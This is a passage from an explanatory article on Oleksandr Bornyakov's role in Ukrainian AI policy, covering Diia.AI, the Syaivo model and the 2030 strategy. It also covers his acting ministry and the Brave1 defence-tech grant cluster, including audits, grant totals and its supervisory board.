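The EU then pushed for faster progress. In March 2026 the European Commission included AI rules among its conditions for Ukraine's accession, and a national programme approved in April provides for a separate AI law, according to the Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). In June a working group of more than 100 people met for the first time to discuss the future law and regulator. The ministry, by then under Bornyakov, said the group would write the law during 2026, according to dev.ua's *In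 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law* (2026). A draft finished by the end of December would meet the roadmap's deadline, which applied only to developing the law. Parliament would still have to pass it, and someone would have to set up the regulator.

The EU also agreed in 2026 to postpone its own restrictions on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Щось пішло не так* ("Something went wrong"). The recruitment company therefore has 16 more months to prepare its product for Germany, and Ukraine's decision to wait hurts exporters less than it would have, but the delay does not help the applicant in Kyiv.

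### Diia.AI and the "agentic state"

As acting minister, Bornyakov talked far more about using AI in government than about regulating it. His first priority was the "agentic state", in which people say what they need and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, do the paperwork. Fedorov had already announced work on "the world's first agentic state" while still minister, The Record reported.

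The main example is Diia.AI, which started in autumn 2025 as an assistant on the Diia web portal. By June 2026, about 350,000 people had sent it two million messages, an average of fewer than six each. An agent in the Diia app followed in May 2026, and about three million people used it in the first month to obtain official extracts and pay fines. These are the ministry's figures, published in the Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). According to RazomUA's *Million in a Week*, Bornyakov puts Diia's total users at 24 million, so about one in eight used the agent in its first month. The figures do not cover how often the agent made mistakes or failed to finish a task.

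At Forbes AI Day 2026, Bornyakov presented voice assistants for the ministry's hotline and said people would soon be able to talk to the Diia portal "instead of clicking and searching", dev.ua reported.

He also described a tool that analyses every government decision and produces a table of who gains from it. The tool might rate a decision as negative for citizens but positive for business. Bornyakov expected the prime minister and the speaker of parliament to eventually get such a briefing on every bill. He told the news site Apostrof that nobody could rely on the results completely, according to dev.ua.

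The ministry is thus drafting rules for AI while building AI systems for the state. Issuing an extract is a low-stakes task, but the EU AI Act classifies software that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. If Ukraine copied the Act, an agent that made such assessments would have to meet the strict requirements for high-risk systems.

### The Syaivo language model

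Syaivo ("radiance") is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that the ministry is developing with the mobile operator Kyivstar. It is meant to handle Ukrainian language and culture well and to run on servers in Ukraine, so that public services do not have to send data abroad.

The project fell behind schedule, and Bornyakov blamed legal problems more than technical ones. A private company may risk training a model on text copied from the internet without permission. But if the state did so, a copyright claim could undermine every public service that used the model, according to *From Digital State to Agentic State*, Digital State UA's summary of his first interview as acting minister. The ministry was therefore working on a legal basis for using books, archives and public web pages.

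The developers started from Gemma, a model that Google lets others download and adapt. Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. They also built a Ukrainian tokeniser, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. A tokeniser designed mainly for English tends to cut Ukrainian words into more pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run.

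The ministry planned to present a first version of the model at the end of spring 2026 and later release it for anyone to use, according to The Public's *Ukraine is creating its own AI*. dev.ua has since reported that closed testing has begun.

### The strategy to 2030

In June 2026 Bornyakov said he wanted Ukraine to be among the world's top three countries for the use of AI in the public sector by 2030. From 15 to 30 June, the ministry held a public consultation on a draft strategy, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту України на період до 2030 року* ("AI Development Strategy of Ukraine to 2030").

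Its draft action plan sets more modest targets that are easier to check. Diia's AI agent should offer at least 20 services by December 2027, and a pilot of "GovCopilot", an assistant for civil servants' routine work, is due by December 2026. The ministry also wants a common platform for building and testing the government's AI systems by December 2028. All three deadlines fall after Bornyakov's departure.

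### The risks he has named

In his published remarks on AI, Bornyakov mentions fairly practical risks: that abrupt regulation will hold back companies, that unlicensed training data will expose the state to legal claims, and that AI analysis will be wrong. The ministry's White Paper has a longer list, which includes discrimination, fraud, deepfakes and manipulation.

Bornyakov's views on whether AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe are unknown. No statement by him on either subject is known, and most of his interviews were about public services and the technology industry. The Ukrainian government has taken positions on AI risk, but these are not evidence of his own view. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The ministry's guide, *Delegate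 the routine to AI*, advises more caution as systems become more autonomous and calls human oversight essential.

### AI policy under Ferchuk

Oksana Ferchuk, who became minister in July 2026, has so far kept the policy. Three weeks into the job, she had not replaced the deputy ministers or dropped the existing strategy, according to Ihor Pylypiv and Alina Poliakova, who interviewed her for Ekonomichna Pravda (2026). In September, the ministry's chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, said that the ministry was first helping companies prepare for the EU AI Act and that a Ukrainian law would follow, according to the IT Ukraine Association's *Development of the AI Ecosystem and Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026). Bornyakov said almost exactly the same when he presented the White Paper in 2024. The ministry's website *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* lists Bornyakov, with his new title at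 Brave1, alongside Ferchuk and Kyslyi under the heading "Visionaries".

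## Acting minister and chair of the Brave1 board, 2026

On 13 January 2026 parliament dismissed Fedorov as first deputy prime minister and minister of digital transformation, and the next day it appointed him minister of defence. He had been the last member of the 2019 cabinet still in his original post, according to Olha Bereziuk's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has received an interim head*. A cabinet order of 14 January temporarily gave his duties at the digital ministry to Bornyakov, Andrii Muravskyi reported the next day in *Ukrainian government appoints acting minister of digital transformation*.

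In Ukraine, parliament appoints most ministers on the prime minister's nomination, with at least 226 votes. The cabinet alone can appoint an acting minister, by order. He runs the ministry day to day but is not a full member of the government, and the cabinet can replace him with another order.

People in the ministry and in politics expected parliament to confirm Bornyakov once the government had found the votes, but the government never found them. Ihor Pylypiv, writing in Ekonomichna Pravda in July, blamed a campaign of criticism by some members of parliament, first against Bornyakov and later against Fedorov and the defence ministry. The disputes were about particular digital systems and the gambling market, among other things.

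### Six months in charge

The ministry promised continuity. Its statement on his appointment, which dev.ua published as *Not a change of course, but a continuation of the path*, listed these priorities besides AI:

- bringing Ukrainian digital policy into line with the EU's and joining its digital single market
- Diia City Invest, a plan to make venture capital funds easier to set up in Ukraine
- legalising virtual assets
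- wider use of robots in the economy
- continued support for Brave1

Bornyakov had taken up two of these, venture funds and virtual assets, soon after joining the ministry. Diia City Invest was still "in development" six years later.

The cabinet also appointed a new deputy minister, Oleksandr Zakusylo, an information security specialist who had worked at the ministry since early 2020. His main task was to launch three large systems, eExcise, eCourt and eNotary, according to UNN's *Oleksandr Zakusylo appointed Deputy Minister of Digital Transformation*. He also took over open data and Trembita, the system through which state registers exchange information.

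On leaving, Bornyakov said in a Facebook post reported by ZN.UA that in six months the Diia app had gained 34 new services, 13 new public service centres had opened, and 1,412 schools had joined Mriia, the state's digital education system. These are his own figures, and some of the services probably began under Fedorov, since new services need legal and technical work before launch. A school can also join Mriia without its teachers using it much.

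He put the Ukrainian Startup Fund's total grants at more than $25 million. In January the ministry had credited him with helping the fund finance 470 start-ups with UAH 380 million, or about $9 million at 2026 exchange rates. The total is unlikely to have grown that much in half a year, so the two figures probably cover different programmes or periods.

KP.UA quoted him as saying he was leaving his successors the launch of eExcise, the second stage of a state monitoring system and the full move to the "agentic state". Zakusylo's first big project was therefore still unfinished in July.

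### The July change of government

On 16 July parliament approved a new cabinet under Prime Minister Koretskyi, with Oksana Ferchuk as minister of digital transformation. Fedorov lost his post as defence minister in the same reshuffle, and people in Kyiv, Dnipro, Zaporizhzhia and other cities protested against his removal. Bornyakov announced that evening that he was leaving the ministry and would continue to work in defence innovation.

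Ferchuk had spent most of her career in telecoms, pay television and delivery companies. She became an adviser to the defence minister in 2022 and later a deputy defence minister for digital transformation. She had worked under Fedorov since January, but she was the first head of the digital ministry from outside his original team.

Pylypiv called her appointment a test of the ministry's maturity. He argued that the ministry's influence had rested largely on Fedorov's political weight and direct access to Zelensky, and that many officials in other parts of government still saw digital reform as little more than a convenient phone service. Bornyakov's half-year as acting minister supports part of this argument. The ministry kept launching services without Fedorov, but it could not get Bornyakov confirmed as minister.

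### How Brave1 began

Brave1 had been part of Bornyakov's work for three years by then. Six state bodies presented it in Kyiv on 26 April 2023: the ministries of economy, defence, digital transformation and strategic industries, the General Staff of the armed forces, and the National Security and Defence Council. They signed a memorandum of cooperation and opened a web portal for applications. Ukraine's Ministry of Economy described Brave1 in *Defense tech to become one of the rapid economic growth drivers* (2023) as a "single window" where developers could deal with the state, the military and investors.

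Bornyakov explained the portal's purpose a few months later in The Record's interview *Ukraine’s deputy minister of digital transformation on building a military tech sector*. Until then, he said, inventors had looked for relatives or friends of friends who could introduce them to the government. A unit at the front might test a product successfully without the General Staff hearing of it. On the portal, every interested body would comment in one place, and products they considered a priority could be certified faster.

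Bornyakov said his ministry coordinated the project, and Bereziuk listed that coordination among Bornyakov's recent duties when he became acting minister. In the interview Bornyakov cited one product that had passed certification in about two months instead of the usual three to five years, though this was his best example and may not be typical. He also thought it had mattered a great deal that the state had earlier raised the maximum profit margin on a private company's military products from 1% to 25%.

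The Innovation Development Fund, a state fund, is the legal body behind Brave1. ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025) reports that Brave1 started on the basis of the fund in 2023, while dev.ua's *Top managers are being replaced at the Innovation Development Fund* reports that Brave1 and the Ukrainian Startup Fund merged into it in early 2025. The fund was already publishing Brave1 grant rules under its present name in May 2024, so the 2025 merger was probably a reorganisation.

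### From application to purchase

Those rules, the Innovation Development Fund's *Положення про Грантову програму Brave1* (2024) ("Regulation on the Brave1 Grant Programme"), set out most of the route. The fund has since raised the grant sizes and tightened several conditions, but the main stages were:

1. The developer submits a product for a defence review, which scores its quality and readiness.
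2. If the scores are high enough, the developer applies for a grant with a list of targets and a budget covering one to six months. Fund staff check the paperwork, usually within two working days.
3. Three experts, whose names the applicant does not learn, each award up to five points for the difference the grant would make and up to five for how achievable the targets are. An application needs an average of 6 out of 10.
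4. The fund's supervisory board votes. Approval takes a majority of all its members, not just of those present.
5. The developer signs a contract, opens a separate bank account for the grant and reports on the spending.

An application with expert scores of 8, 6 and 4 averages exactly 6 and goes to the board. If the third score is 3, the average is 5.67 and the fund rejects the application.

Bornyakov also described products going first to a test site and then to front-line units, whose comments the company can use to make changes. If the product works, the state can order it in quantity. Military units can also buy directly through Brave1 Market, an online marketplace that the ministry opened around the cluster's second anniversary in 2025. The ministry promised that the marketplace would "become the Amazon for the military", according to Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the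 latest technologies for the Ukrainian military*.

A grant does not guarantee an order, and a company can sell to the military without a grant. In 2023 Bornyakov said he did not mind companies supplying a single battalion directly, and that Brave1 was for those that wanted to grow.

### What the state auditors found

The Accounting Chamber, Ukraine's state auditor, examined the fund's work in 2024 and the first half of 2025. It found that the work had practical results, as the armed forces were receiving some of the products the fund had financed and using them in combat.

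The auditors were much more critical of the management. The fund reached only 25% to 85% of several targets for the budget programme, and its quality indicators measured how much money it had spent, not what the money had achieved. No law or regulation defined "Brave1". The supervisory board could disregard the scores and refuse funding without giving a reason. In an announcement carried by ArmyInform, the ministry said the programme had "proven its effectiveness" and mentioned the auditors' recommendations only in general terms.

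The fund changed many of its rules in the first half of 2026, while Bornyakov was acting minister. In a follow-up in May, the Accounting Chamber counted seven of its eight recommendations to the fund as complete. Board members now receive meeting papers at least four working days in advance. In one grant competition, they must record their reasons for rejecting a project that scored higher than others. New contracts require developers to create jobs in proportion to the grant and to report when serial production begins. The fund must also monitor results after a grant ends.

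The ministry itself had completed only one of its three recommendations. One of the other two involved changing the fund's owner. The defence ministry asked for the fund on 5 March, and the digital ministry, under Bornyakov, agreed on 24 March. The transfer was still in progress at the May follow-up, and it is unclear whether the legal steps are complete. In practice, the defence ministry was setting Brave1's grant priorities by July.

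### How much money Brave1 has given

Published totals for Brave1's grants vary widely, mainly because some were out of date when they appeared. The ministry gave a total of over UAH 2.6 billion at the end of December 2025. The total given at an event in early July 2026 was nearly 1,000 grants worth more than UAH 5.8 billion, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*. But Glavcom, reporting Bornyakov's new post on 6 August, gave "over 750 grants" and UAH 3.7 billion, which must be an older figure, probably from the spring.

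The most recent breakdown is from mid-September, in Kompyuternoe Obozrenie's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн* ("Brave1 has already funded Ukrainian defence developments with UAH 6.2 billion"). The averages below are calculated from its figures.

| Programme | Grants | Total, UAH million | Average, UAH million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grant programme | 977 | 2,300 | 2.4 |
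| Competitions to a set specification | 34 | 3,700 | 109 |
| Special grants for priority technologies | 20 | 145 | 7.3 |
| EU-backed programme | 11 | 81 | 7.4 |
| All | 1,042 | about 6,200 | 6.0 |

The UAH 3.7 billion for competitions matches the August total only by coincidence. About 3% of the awards account for 60% of the money, so a typical recipient gets far less than the overall average.

The rapid growth in 2026 fits the budget, which set aside UAH 4.99 billion for the fund that year, according to a document from the Ministry of Digital Transformation. The ministry's December total for the whole period since 2023 is harder to explain, because it is lower than the roughly UAH 2.99 billion in contracts that auditors had already counted for the eighteen months to mid-2025. Perhaps the ministry counted only money it had paid out.

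The defence ministry calls Brave1 "Europe's largest defense-tech venture investor". The description is loose, because a venture investor receives a share of the company, while Brave1's grants are non-repayable.

### Chair of the supervisory board

On 6 August 2026, three weeks after leaving the ministry, Bornyakov announced that he had become chair of Brave1's supervisory board. He thanked "the minister", whom he did not name, and the board's members for their trust. Since Brave1's legal form is the fund, he presumably chairs the fund's board, which votes on grants.

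A supervisory board normally sets direction and checks on management, while the chief executive hires staff and runs the programmes. Bornyakov made a similar distinction in dev.ua's *Oleksandr Bornyakov headed the Supervisory Board of the Brave1 cluster*, saying that he had launched and coordinated changes himself as an official, but that his job now was to "ask the right questions, demand results" and help Brave1 move faster. Still, this board is closer to daily business than most. Judging by the numbers on its minutes, it met 15 times between 19 February and 5 May 2026, more than once a week.

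His first aim is for more grant-funded prototypes to reach serial contracts and deliveries to the armed forces. Brave1 publishes the total numbers of grants and companies, but not the share of grant recipients that later win an order. Sales on Brave1 Market exceeded UAH 35 billion in a year, according to the cluster's then chief executive, but they don't show that share and may include products that never had a grant. The new monitoring rules should provide it, if the fund publishes the result.

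He also wants to attract more private capital, with Brave1 as the entry point for investors. In July he said the cluster had already brought in over $220 million of private investment, which is more than the roughly $140 million total of its grants to September. He did not say how much of that investment would have come without Brave1.

The third aim is a clearer route to foreign markets. On 1 July Airbus signed a memorandum with Brave1 and described it as the cluster's first industrial strategic partnership with a Western company (Airbus, 2026). The Swedish manufacturer Saab signed an agreement at about the same time. Exports may conflict with the state's other interests. Under the grant contracts introduced in May, developers must give the fund at least 30 days' notice before they agree to transfer rights or technology abroad.

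Later in August, Liubov Shypovych, a software specialist, became deputy chair. She co-founded the Dignitas foundation, which supplies drones and training to the military, and advised the prime minister on technology from 2019. According to LB.ua's *Dignitas co-founder Lyubov Shypovych appointed deputy chair of Brave1 supervisory board* (2026), Dignitas expects her to bring developers, buyers and front-line users closer together. She will have to keep that work separate from grant decisions, because the 2024 rules bar applicants from contacting board members during selection.

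Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, left in October after about seventeen months. He said he would stay in the Ukrainian defence sector but did not name his new job, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Гриценюк залишає Brave1* ("Hrytseniuk is leaving Brave1"). Viktor Rudenko remained acting head of the fund, and the chief operating officer, Iryna Zabolotna, was to focus on developing the cluster during the transition. No successor had been announced by 19 October, according to LB.ua's *Андрій Гриценюк йде з посади СЕО Brave1* (2026) ("Andrii Hrytseniuk steps down as CEO of Brave1"). By early December there were no reports of a change in Bornyakov's post.
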